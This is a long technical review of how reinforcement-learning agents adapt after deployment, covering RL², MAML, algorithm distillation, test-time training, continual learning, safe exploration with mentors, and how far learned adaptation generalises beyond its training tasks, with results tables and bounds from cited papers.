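Duan and colleagues tested RL² on slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. With ten machines and 100 pulls, it won 83.5 times on average, compared with 49.9 for random choices and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a strong method designed by mathematicians. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² won 439 times and the Gittins index 464. When they trained the same network to imitate the index's choices, it matched the index's results, so the network could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it.

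### MAML and trained starting weights

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) changes the weights during use. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, train a network's starting weights θ so that one or a few ordinary updates are enough to learn a new task. For task i with loss Lᵢ, one update gives

θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

where α is the step size and ∇Lᵢ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training then chooses θ to minimise

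Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ),

the total loss after the update. The starting weights can perform badly on every task as long as they are easy to improve. If a robot must run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others, for example, no single policy without memory can do both. MAML looks for weights that a small change can turn into either a good forwards runner or a good backwards one.

In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the return. The agent plays K episodes with the starting weights, uses the rewards to estimate the gradient and updates the weights. In training, it then plays more episodes with the new weights to measure how much the update helped.

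Jacob Beck and Risto Vuorio compared RL² and MAML on the podcast TalkRL. RL² is the better choice when performance matters from the first step, because MAML has to collect data before it can adapt. But MAML's update is a standard learning rule that people designed, so it may still make progress on a new task unlike those in training. They also said that MAML has proved very difficult to use for reinforcement learning.

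### Learning from recorded histories

RL² has to interact with environments during training. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained an agent to learn from recordings instead. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything that happened, from its first clumsy attempts to its final policy. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in these recordings by minimising

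L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where aₜ is the recorded action, oₜ is the current observation, and hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The sum covers every step of every recording.

The actions in each recording get better over time. To predict them accurately, the transformer has to infer how good the policy is so far and how the next actions will improve on it. This requires a history that spans several episodes, because improvement is rarely visible within one. Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer on recordings of experts only, which show how to do each task but not the process of learning it.

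In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a grid of 81 squares, with 20 steps per episode. It knew its own position and received a reward at the goal. The transformer improved from episode to episode with its weights fixed, and needed less experience than the algorithm that had produced the recordings. During use, only the history in the network's input changes. That history must include rewards, since nothing else shows where the goal is.

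### Test-time training without rewards

Rewards are often unavailable after deployment. A simulator can calculate how far a robot's hand is from a cup, but measuring this in a customer's home may require extra sensors. Test-time training avoids the problem by using a self-supervised task, whose correct answers come from the input data. For example, the network can be trained to predict how far an image has been rotated. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) introduced the method for image classifiers. The method updates the network's weights on each test image before the network predicts a label.

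Unlike test-time training, broader training relies on someone predicting what might change. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) points out that robustness to one kind of change, such as a particular type of image noise, often doesn't carry over to another.

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, applied the idea to agents. They divided the policy network into a feature extractor, which processes the camera image, and a second part that chooses the action. A third part receives the features of two successive images and predicts which action the agent took between them. Its loss for continuous actions is

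‖aₜ − g(f(sₜ), f(sₜ₊₁))‖²,

where f is the feature extractor and g is the part that makes the prediction. The agent always knows its own actions, so it can calculate this loss anywhere. Training minimises this loss along with the usual reinforcement learning loss. During use, the agent takes one step to reduce the prediction loss after each new image, which changes the feature extractor and leaves the part that chooses actions alone.

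The method improved performance in 31 of 36 test environments, which had new colours, backgrounds, lighting or distracting objects. It raised the average return in a walking task with changed colours by 15% in episodes of normal length and by 44% in episodes ten times as long. It also beat an agent trained on 100 random colour schemes in six of nine tasks with new colours. These changes mostly affect how the world looks, not what the agent should do. The prediction loss contains no information about the goal, so it can't correct an agent whose goal has moved.

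### The argument that learning must never stop

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that an agent stops learning, in this sense, if it permanently adopts one of a fixed set of behaviours. For example, an RL² agent has stopped learning if it finds the target in a maze and then takes the same route forever.

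Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think that real environments are nearly always of this kind. They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis. In Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed said that for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. They make the case at length in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where Sutton says the world must be far more complex than any one agent because it contains many others. An agent can only approximate the world, and should keep adjusting its approximation to the part it is in.

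For example, a learner that can only represent straight lines can't fit the whole parabola y = x². The line that fits best near x = 1 is far off at x = 3. But if the learner keeps adjusting its line as it moves along the curve, it can stay accurate near its current position.

More computing power may not remove the need to adapt. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* notes that more computing power also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, which gives them more to model. The paper also describes a rival idea, the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on enough varied data converge on a shared representation of reality. If so, an agent trained in a good enough learned simulation should work in the real world without further learning.

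Sutton and Javed's interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that engineers had repeatedly compared the simulator with real roads and corrected it, and asked why the agent shouldn't do this itself. His reply supports the claim that someone must keep learning from the real world, but not that the deployed agent must. A company can collect failures, retrain the policy, test it and release a new version every few months. That is too slow for a robot whose motor is wearing out, but may be fast enough to handle changes in road markings.

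Sutton also doubts that a language model can reach expert-level ability if its weights never change in use. That seems too strong, since such models already do a good deal of expert work. Sutton and Javed have long experience with the question, but they also have a commercial interest in it, because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the argument in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They model the agent as a small part of the computation that makes up its environment, so the environment always has greater capacity than the agent. In their setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. But the agent's objective is to keep producing behaviour that is increasingly complex and still predictable from its past experience. This objective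 almost guarantees the conclusion, and many useful tasks don't share it.

### Why continual learning is difficult

One problem with simply continuing to train a network after deployment is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning from new data destroys what the network learned earlier. Javed says that updating a whole model on a single new example damages its previous knowledge. The makers of the coding tool Cursor avoid this by updating on large batches of data from many users, but a household robot has only its own experience to learn from.

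The other problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning new things. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found that this loss can be severe over a sequence of thousands of image classification tasks. Its remedy, continual backpropagation, uses ordinary gradient updates but also regularly gives a few selected units new random weights. Sutton's explanation is that networks need random variety to form new features, and that ordinary training supplies it only at the start.

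For forgetting, Sutton proposes giving every weight its own step size:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ.

The network would learn the step sizes αᵢ as well as the weights. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights and leave the rest of the network's knowledge intact. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed expect to need a couple of years to make the parts work well together. They also think a model would have to be trained with their algorithms from the beginning, so the algorithms couldn't just be switched on in an existing model.

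Experiments suggest that the difficulty of continuing to adapt is connected to the nonlinear steps that make networks powerful. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep networks without those steps don't lose plasticity, though they can represent only linear functions. Lewandowski and colleagues similarly found that ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting in their test, while linear ones did better as they grew.

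The methods differ in what changes during use and in the feedback they need.

| Method | What changes during use | Feedback needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | The network's memory | A reward signal at each step |
| MAML | The weights | Rewards from several episodes |
| Algorithm distillation | The history in the input | Rewards, as part of the history |
| Test-time training | The weights, mainly of the feature extractor | Observations and the agent's own actions |
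| Continual learning | The weights, indefinitely | Whatever signal the network trains on, usually rewards |

### Harm from exploration

An agent that learns by trying things will sometimes try harmful ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an extreme case, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent learns which is which only after making a permanent choice, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result.

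In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar. They prove that some caution is necessary, because for some distributions of inputs, an agent that always acts in the first round has an infinite expected loss. They also prove that caution isn't enough if all inputs are very far from the familiar ones, since acting might then be good or disastrous and the agent can't safely find out which. Their algorithm therefore acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs.

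Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. The agent asks in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. They prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer, even when some mistakes are permanent. However, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions n grows. The bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to

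T^(−1/(2n + 2)),

where T is the number of steps. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten. The method also depends on recognising unfamiliar situations in time, and Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agents, when they relied on their own internal state, asked for help only after making mistakes.

### Behaviour that changes after testing

Continued learning can also undo safe behaviour. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an agent that played the video game Pong while a human overseer blocked actions defined as catastrophic. The overseer then stopped blocking them, and the agent received a penalty for each one instead. It learned to avoid most of them but still attempted about one every 80 episodes. Turning off learning cut the rate to about one every 330 episodes, and turning off learning while making the agent always choose its most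 probable action cut it to zero. When the agent always chose its most probable action but kept learning, the rate rose to about one every 13 episodes. Continued learning was therefore a cause of the failures in this experiment.

If a policy's weights change after a safety test, the result may no longer hold. Sutton acknowledges that developers keep a language model's knowledge correct by checking it during training and then freezing the weights. He describes finding a replacement for this method as his company's biggest ambition. Javed wants each user to be able to teach a personal copy of a model. Every copy would then be slightly different, and the developer would not have tested any of them in its current form.

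Fixed weights make testing easier, but an RL² agent can still behave differently after different experiences, so testers need to examine it after many possible histories as well as in many environments. They can reset its memory and reproduce a failure, which is harder when an agent's weights have been changing for months, unless someone has saved every version.

### Which failures adaptation can repair

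Adaptation works best when the agent gets informative feedback before it has done much damage. A robot with a weak motor can detect that its arm moves too little and send stronger commands. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin could learn to collect it if it still received rewards after deployment. Without rewards, test-time training might help it cope with new colours but would not teach it to collect the coin. If the reward signal is wrong, further learning can make the agent's behaviour worse.

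The feedback also has to arrive in time. MAML needs complete episodes before its first update, so it can't help a robot when it first steps onto ice. An agent with memory might, if it hasn't fallen, respond within a few steps.

Biedenkapp's minimal example shows how much an agent's reward can depend on whether it can continue after its first mistake. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns 1 whenever they differ. Suppose the agent can't see the context, which stays the same for ten steps. The table gives the expected total reward when a wrong action ends the run and when it doesn't.

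| After a wrong action | Always repeat the first action | Remember the first reward and adjust |
|---|---|---|
| The run continues | 5 | 9.5 |
| The run ends | 5 | 5 |

If the run continues, the agent can learn everything it needs to know from one reward, and it makes at most one mistake. If the run ends, the ability to adapt does not help. The agent could do better only if it had information before it acted, whether from training, a sensor or a mentor.

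## Whether learned adaptation reaches beyond its training tasks

An agent that survives its first mistake still has to know what to do next. In methods such as RL² and algorithm distillation, a network learns how to adapt from its training tasks. This adaptation rule is also a function approximator, trained on a distribution of tasks, so meta-learning may move the extrapolation problem from states to tasks without solving it.

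Suppose we train a network on many curves of the form y = ax², with a between 1 and 2. The network receives one point from a curve and must predict the value at x = 3. Given the point (1, 1.5), it can infer that a is 1.5 and predict 13.5. But the point (1, 5) means a is 5, and no training curve was that steep. If the network predicts as though a were 2, the highest value in its training, it outputs 18 when the true value is 45.

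Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that most meta-RL methods with fixed weights identify which training tasks a new task resembles, then act as if it were one of them.

### Memory and gradient updates

*Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, 2025) uses the example of a robot cook to compare adaptation through memory with adaptation through gradient updates. A cook that adapts through memory can learn never to touch a hot surface twice, while one that updates its weights may touch it several times. But if no training kitchen had a stove, the cook that relies on memory is unlikely to learn to use one, whereas the cook that updates its weights still could, given enough data.

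This advantage holds only if the new task provides a usable signal. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for reaching its goal, reaches it once in 1,000 episodes, and updates its weights every 20 episodes. Only about 2% of its early updates will include any reward, and it will learn nothing from the rest.

An agent that adapts through memory can sometimes handle tasks that look very different from those in training. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports on an agent tested on slot machines whose best arms were the opposite of the best arms in training. The agent's choices still improved as its history grew, even though its weights were fixed. Memorising the training tasks can't explain that improvement. The agent may have improved because its network takes a history as input, and a history in which one arm keeps paying out looks much the same whichever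 arm it is, so an unfamiliar task can still produce familiar histories.

### A learned rule that left its training range

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how much of a task space training has to cover. Their experiment involved prediction, not control, which let them define the distance between tasks exactly. Each task was a list of ten weights, w, and the correct output for an input x was

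y = w · x.

A transformer received up to 50 examples from a task and had to predict the next output. Each task was defined by a weight vector of length 1, so the tasks formed the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. Training used only the tasks within an angle φ of a central task, which form a cap of the sphere. At φ = 180°, the cap is the whole sphere.

When φ was below about 120°, the transformer predicted well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above about 120°, it did almost equally well everywhere, including on tasks nearly opposite the cap's centre. Those opposite tasks were at least 55° from any training task and outside the training tasks' convex hull, so the transformer extrapolated in the space of tasks without any change to its weights.

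However, it required very high coverage. Most of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so a 120° cap contains about 94% of the possible tasks. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135°, where the cap contains more than 99% of them. Performance outside the cap had begun to improve at 45°, where the cap contains less than 1% of the tasks, but the improvement was still far from complete.

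A learner that made perfect use of its training distribution would have done worse. Its best estimate of w is an average over the tasks it considers possible,

ŵ = Σ P(w | examples) · w,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous tasks. Tasks outside the cap have a probability of zero, so the estimate is always a weighted average of training tasks and can't leave their convex hull. The transformer extrapolated because it had not learned this solution. The same problem affects the ideal adaptive agent that Ghosh and colleagues describe, which can't consider an environment that its beliefs rule out.

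Both the number and the range of training tasks mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Models trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap. Beck thinks that learning to adapt reliably to new control tasks may take tens of thousands of training tasks. Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, has 50.

### Tests that interpolation can pass

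In a common test of in-context reinforcement learning, the agent must find a goal hidden in a grid. Researchers train the agent on some goal positions and test it on others, as Laskin and colleagues did with algorithm distillation. Moeini and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to pass by interpolating. If the training goals are on the black squares of a chessboard and the test goals are on the white ones, every test goal is new but has training goals right beside it, so the agent can combine routes it already knows.

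Their own test puts most of the training goals and obstacles near the centre of the map and most of the test ones near the edges. The chance of an obstacle on a square at distance d from the centre is proportional to

e^(−αd) in training and e^(αd) in testing,

where a larger α separates the two more sharply. Goals follow the same pattern. In one version, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles, knows only its own position, and pays a cost of 1 whenever it steps on an obstacle. It has to remember where the obstacles are from one episode to the next. Another version uses simulated robots that can't sense the goal or the obstacles from a distance.

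Moeini and colleagues trained their agent, SCARED, by reinforcement learning with a penalty for exceeding a cost budget. Over successive test episodes, its returns rose and its costs fell in every environment. A version of algorithm distillation did the same in the grid, but more slowly. With the simulated robots, its returns rose but its costs did not fall. A version of MAML with a penalty for costs failed to adapt well in any environment, although it could update its weights.

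MAML's failure shows that the advantage of gradient updates depends heavily on the task. An agent without memory has to store the position of every hidden obstacle in its weights, and a few updates from rare rewards do this poorly.

The test is harder than the chessboard, but its goals aren't strictly outside the training range. At any finite α, every square can still hold a goal in training, so the two distributions overlap. If α were 0.5, about 18% of training goals in the 9 × 9 grid would be on the outermost squares. The results therefore show that agents can adapt to layouts that were rare in training, but not that they can extrapolate to layouts that never occurred.

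### Higher speeds and new directions

*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter split between training and test tasks. They trained agents to run at target speeds from the lower part of a range between 0.1 and 3.0, then tested them on the higher speeds. They did the same with the direction in which a simulated ant had to run. The agents had a few episodes to adapt, and their weights stayed fixed.

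The table compares these results with tests on a random split of tasks from the full range. Returns on the speed task are negative, so returns closer to zero are better.

| Method | Speed, random split | Speed, higher than in training | Direction, random split | Direction, outside training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context Q-learning | −35 | −83 | 813 | 665 |
| IC-IQL | −57 | −102 | 713 | 540 |
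| DICP | −67 | −117 | 745 | 580 |
| Algorithm distillation | −67 | −113 | 215 | 159 |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | −78 | −137 | 591 | 205 |

In-context Q-learning had the best score in every column. It first trains a world model to predict the next state and reward, then uses part of that model to turn recent experience into a short description of the task. Liu and colleagues think this is why it extrapolates well. The mechanics of running are much the same at any speed, and a model of them doesn't depend on which policy collected the data.

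The results give this explanation only limited support. On the speed task, in-context Q-learning lost 48 points outside the training range, while the six other in-context methods tested lost between 39 and 59. It started with a better score and kept its lead, but its drop was not noticeably smaller. In an ablation on the random split, removing the world model lowered the speed score from −35 to −56, so the model clearly helped there. Repeating that ablation at the higher speeds would test the explanation more directly.

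Higher speeds may also be harder for any agent, which could account for some of the loss. The direction test has a different weakness. Directions form a circle, so a target of 350° is only 20° from one of 10°, and test directions near either end of the excluded range are close to training directions.

### New kinds of task

Adapting to a new kind of task, such as opening a drawer after learning to push blocks, is usually much harder than adapting to a variation on a familiar one, such as running faster. Meta-World's ML1 test varies the goal within one kind of task, while ML10 and ML45 train agents on 10 or 45 kinds and test them on others. *Meta-World+* (2025) found only modest results for RL² and MAML on ML10 and ML45, and no statistically significant difference between them. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly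 notes that even 45 training tasks have often not been enough for agents to adapt to an unseen one.

Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, did considerably better, with success rates above 50% on the unseen kinds of task. METTA's memory is a small network that takes a gradient step after each observation:

M ← M − η∇‖f_M(k) − v‖²/2,

where M is the memory's weights, η is the step size, and k and v are two learned summaries of the latest step. This is a form of test-time training, but it differs from ordinary policy updates in an important way. Earlier training determined what k and v contain, so the update rule is itself fitted to the training tasks.

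When Najar and colleagues switched these updates off, performance on ML10 hardly changed, so the updates can't explain METTA's success on new kinds of task. The agent can see the goal's position in ML10, so it mainly has to recognise the kind of task, and its internal representations of the unseen tasks were close to those of related training tasks. The updates mattered much more in a maze with a reward only at a hidden goal, and in a pushing task with a hidden target. In these experiments, test-time training helped agents find missing information more than it helped them with unfamiliar skills.

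In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 928 million parameters on a much broader set of tasks. It learned from 209 tasks in ten domains, including driving, heating control and robotics, and was tested on 46 new tasks from the same domains. Scores were scaled so that a random policy would get 0% and the policy that supplied the demonstrations would get 100%. With 2,500 recorded steps from a demonstrator in its input, the model scored between 78% and 102% in four domains. It did about as well in eight of the ten domains when it started with no demonstrations.

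The exceptions were ML45 and a set of two-handed manipulation tasks, where the model did worse without demonstrations. Polubarov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model exploits information better than it explores. It also has separate input and output networks for each group of tasks with the same sensors and actions, so it can't transfer to an entirely new domain.

Recent history can be enough for an agent to adapt to changes in its own body or vehicle. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) trained a policy to infer the context from its past states and actions, and tested it on 100 unseen vehicles in a racing game. The method matched or beat existing ones across several environments. But driving a new car around a track is again a variation on a familiar task.

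### Meta-learning against ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a simpler way to adapt. It trains one policy on many tasks, then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning on the new one. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Abbeel and James (2022) compared it with three meta-RL methods on three sets of tasks that use camera or game images. The methods were RL², Reptile (a simpler relative of MAML) and PEARL, which summarises recent experience for a policy with fixed weights. They used each meta-RL method only where it suited the underlying algorithm, so Reptile is the only one tested on all three sets.

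| Test | Training | Adaptation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Up to 10,000 levels | 2 million steps on each of 20 new levels | Fine-tuning beat Reptile; RL² did not improve |
| Robot arm | 10 tasks | Practice on an unseen task, repeated for five tasks | Fine-tuning matched Reptile and beat PEARL |
| Atari | Up to 10 games | 100,000 steps on each of five new games | Mixed results for fine-tuning and Reptile; PEARL did not adapt |

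PEARL may have failed because the training tasks looked so different that a single image was enough to tell them apart, so the policy never had to learn to use its summary of past experience.

The comparison is good evidence that the extra complexity of meta-RL often isn't worth it, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning extrapolates. On the Atari games, an agent trained from scratch was competitive with every pretrained one, so there was little useful transfer for any method to exploit. And 2 million steps on a CoinRun level is much slower than the adaptation RL² is designed for.

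Recent work mostly develops one approach or the other without repeating this comparison. *METTA* compares its agent with seven meta-RL methods but not with multi-task training followed by fine-tuning. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses online reinforcement learning to fine-tune pretrained agents in environments left out of pretraining.

Beck's thesis suggests that learning to use examples in the input works well together with fine-tuning, although the experiment involves predicting the effects of mutations on proteins, not controlling an agent. The model learned to use such examples by training across many proteins, and was then fine-tuned on 128 examples from a new protein. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects, compared with 0.49 without fine-tuning and 0.35 without the training across proteins.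 Reptile, which prepares for fine-tuning during training, reached 0.54 with three times as many gradient computations. Unlike this model, which was given correct answers to learn from, an agent has to find its own rewards.

### Learned update rules in new games

Meta-learning can also find the update rule that trains an agent. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes Disco57, a rule learned from agents playing 57 Atari games. It outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on those games. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page reports that Disco57 was also competitive or better in domains not used to learn the rule, including Procgen and the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, learned from 103 environments, was stronger.

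These rules generalize further than the policies in the earlier tests, but they have a different job, which is only to turn rewards into useful weight changes. That problem is much the same in every game. The rules don't need to contain anything specific to NetHack, because each new agent starts from scratch and learns its game through long practice.

The training environments may not have to resemble the test environments. *GREMLIN* (2026) learned a rule from 16 artificial environments generated by networks with random weights. Agents trained with that rule did better on all 26 test games than agents trained with an unlearned version of it. The unlearned version is a weak baseline, but the result shows that something learned in the random environments carried over. An earlier rule, Learned Policy Gradient, transferred from simple grid worlds to Atari, though Zhao and colleagues note that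 it fell short of the best results there.

Transfer isn't guaranteed, even between similar tasks. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), language models rewrote reinforcement learning algorithms to improve them on one simulated walking or running task. Each of the four best programs was then tested on eight other tasks. Two improved on the standard algorithm in seven tasks, one in six, and one in only two. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers had rarely compared different ways of learning these algorithms, so it is hard to say which kind transfers best.

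### Adaptation in large models

Test-time training has also spread to larger models. Najar and colleagues cite promising results from memories like METTA's in language modelling, genomics and video generation. But they describe these problems as depending on information from far back in the input. Recalling the start of a long document doesn't necessarily require a model to learn a task unlike those in its training.

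Moeini and colleagues cite evidence that language models can keep improving at a task when their input includes earlier attempts and the rewards for each. This is in-context reinforcement learning without any special training for it. As with other successes of large models, it is hard to tell how far this ability extends beyond the training tasks. The o3 model's results on ARC-AGI are more informative, but o3 doesn't update its weights.

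### How far adaptation has reached

The methods that work on tasks furthest from their training are the slowest to adapt. Agents that adapt through memory need only a few episodes. They have handled layouts that were rare in training and, with clearly worse performance, speeds above the training range. They have succeeded in about half of their attempts at new kinds of robot-arm task. Fine-tuning has worked on new tasks for a familiar robot arm, but it gave no reliable advantage on new Atari games. Learned update rules have worked in new games, but every agent has to be trained from scratch.

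Goddard and colleagues' experiment suggests a reason for this trade-off. Given only a few examples from a task inside the cap, the models trained on narrow caps beat least squares, the standard formula for fitting any linear function. They needed fewer examples because their training had built in the assumption that new tasks resemble old ones, and the same assumption caused errors outside the cap. A robot on ice needs this kind of shortcut, but the shortcut is reliable only if training included surfaces that behave somewhat like ice.

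## Whether better architectures close the gap for agents

Learned adaptation relies on new tasks resembling old ones. An engineer can sometimes build a more dependable assumption into the policy. If a robot's left and right sides are mirror images, for example, it shouldn't need to practise left and right turns separately. Building the right operation into a network works well for some calculations, such as finding shortest paths. Agents are a harder case because their designers rarely know the best policy and because small errors can carry an agent into unfamiliar states.

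### Arithmetic output layers

One proposal is to end the policy network with a layer that does arithmetic. A neural addition unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Training pushes each weight towards −1, 0 or 1, so the unit adds some inputs, subtracts others and ignores the rest. If the right action depends on a sum or difference, the unit should still compute it correctly when the inputs are much larger than in training.

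Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea in a simulation of 12 city bus lines. At each stop, the agent decides how long to hold the bus, up to 60 seconds, to keep buses from bunching. The agents trained at normal passenger demand and were then tested at up to 50 times that level.

Zhang and colleagues compared four output designs, or heads. The arithmetic head combined an addition unit with a quadratic term. The other three were an ordinary ReLU network, a network of tanh units (which level off for large inputs), and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (which learns a curve for each connection). All four agents trained with the same six changes for stability, such as using the lowest of several value estimates and rescaling the rewards. A second ReLU agent trained without these changes. The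 table gives median returns in thousands, and returns closer to zero are better.

| Agent | Normal demand | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, not stabilised | −861 | −939 | −1,134 | −1,267 | −1,416 |
| ReLU | −770 | −827 | −919 | −1,076 | −1,314 |
| Arithmetic | −772 | −807 | −950 | −1,098 | −1,293 |
| Tanh | −786 | −897 | −986 | −1,087 | −1,239 |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold | −756 | −820 | −971 | −1,121 | −1,335 |

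Stabilising the training accounted for most of the gain. At ten times normal demand, it improved the ReLU agent's return by 215,000, while the best and worst of the four heads differed by only 67,000. The arithmetic head did best only at five times normal demand. At 50 times, the tanh head did best, perhaps because the 60-second limit stops the right action from growing with demand. When demand rose and fell during the day, the stabilised ReLU agent did best on all three schedules.

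The six changes were tested together, along with a penalty on large weights, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. No agent was trained at high demand for comparison, so it is also unclear how much of the remaining loss was avoidable.

The agent with the arithmetic head did worse than the stabilised ReLU agent on Hopper, the one-legged robot, when a sideways wind absent from training pushed the robot. When the wind's force was five times the weight of the robot's torso, the arithmetic agent's median return fell from 990 to 62, while the ReLU agent's fell from 1,008 to 255. Each figure comes from only three training runs.

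### A bound on the policy's error

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a policy's action can drift from that of a reference policy, such as an ideal controller. Let x₀ be a familiar state, x an unfamiliar one, and d the displacement between them. Then

‖π(x) − π_ref(x)‖ ≤ δ + ε‖d‖ + (L/2)‖d‖².

The first term, δ, is the largest possible difference between the two policies' actions at x₀. The second allows for a difference in slope at x₀, meaning how strongly each policy's action responds to small changes in the state. If the slopes differ by up to ε, the gap between the actions can grow in proportion to the distance from x₀. The third allows the difference in slope to grow too, by up to L per unit of distance. The same formula limits the gap between two cars, given their initial gap, their initial difference in speed and a limit on their difference in acceleration.

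Suppose δ = 0.02, ε = 0.05 and L = 0.1. In the bus simulation, actions run from −1 to 1, and a difference of 1 means 30 seconds of holding time.

| Distance | δ | ε‖d‖ | (L/2)‖d‖² | Limit on the difference | In seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 30.6 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.20 | 3.62 | 108.6 |

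The last row is useless because no two holding times can differ by more than 60 seconds. A network that continues x² along its tangent at x = 3 has an error of (x − 3)². This exactly equals the bound, which is d² because δ and ε are 0 and L is 2.

The bound is only as informative as the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues' default reference is the policy's own straight-line continuation, which makes δ and ε zero. The bound then limits how far the policy departs from that line, but a policy that follows the line exactly can still choose bad actions. The distance d is also measured between states, so it isn't simply the 50-fold increase in demand.

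An addition unit is linear, so its own L is zero, but this doesn't make the whole policy linear. If earlier layers turn the state x into the feature x², and the last layer multiplies by 3, the output is 3x². In general, for a last layer H applied to features G,

L ≤ L_H K_G² + K_H L_G,

where K limits a function's slope and L limits how fast that slope changes. A linear last layer removes the first term but not the second. In the example, K_H is 3 and L_G is 2, which gives 6, the rate at which the slope of 3x² changes.

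The tested agent also had a quadratic term, a final tanh function and earlier layers of leaky ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0.01 to 1 at zero. No finite L covers such a jump, so the theorem doesn't apply where the agent's path crosses one. Zhang and colleagues have since designed a version with smooth features, for which they can calculate L, but their experiments don't include it.

### Fewer states to learn

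A different approach is to make the agent ignore differences that don't matter. In the children's game of hot and cold, a player can find a hidden object without knowing where anything is, as long as they know whether each step brings them closer. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies a version of this game on an endless grid. The agent never sees its position, only "warm" or "cold" after each move. It trains within three steps of the goal and is tested much further away.

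The full history of moves and signals is different almost every time, so an agent that treated every history as a separate state would soon reach a state it had never seen. A state abstraction groups histories together and gives each group one policy. Here the abstraction keeps only the last few moves and signals. With four possible moves and two possible signals at each step, there are at most 4,096 histories of four steps, but almost 17 million of eight.

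In tests that started 50 steps from the goal, a memory of four steps worked best. One or two steps gave too little information about the goal's direction. With more than four, the agent increasingly encountered histories it had not seen in training and had to act at random. For example, an agent that starts far from its goal sees many long runs of warm signals, which it rarely or never saw if it trained close to the goal.

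Mustakim and Lehnert prove a bound on the return an agent loses in the test, which separates the error from merging unlike states from the error in carrying over what the agent learned. One term in a simplified version is

(S − 1) / (T + S − 1),

where S is the number of abstract states and T the number of training steps. It describes how often the agent should expect to meet an abstract state that it never saw in training. With 1,000 training steps, it is about 1% for 10 abstract states and 50% for 1,000. The calculation treats every pattern of visits as equally likely, so it shows a tendency and doesn't predict performance on a particular task.

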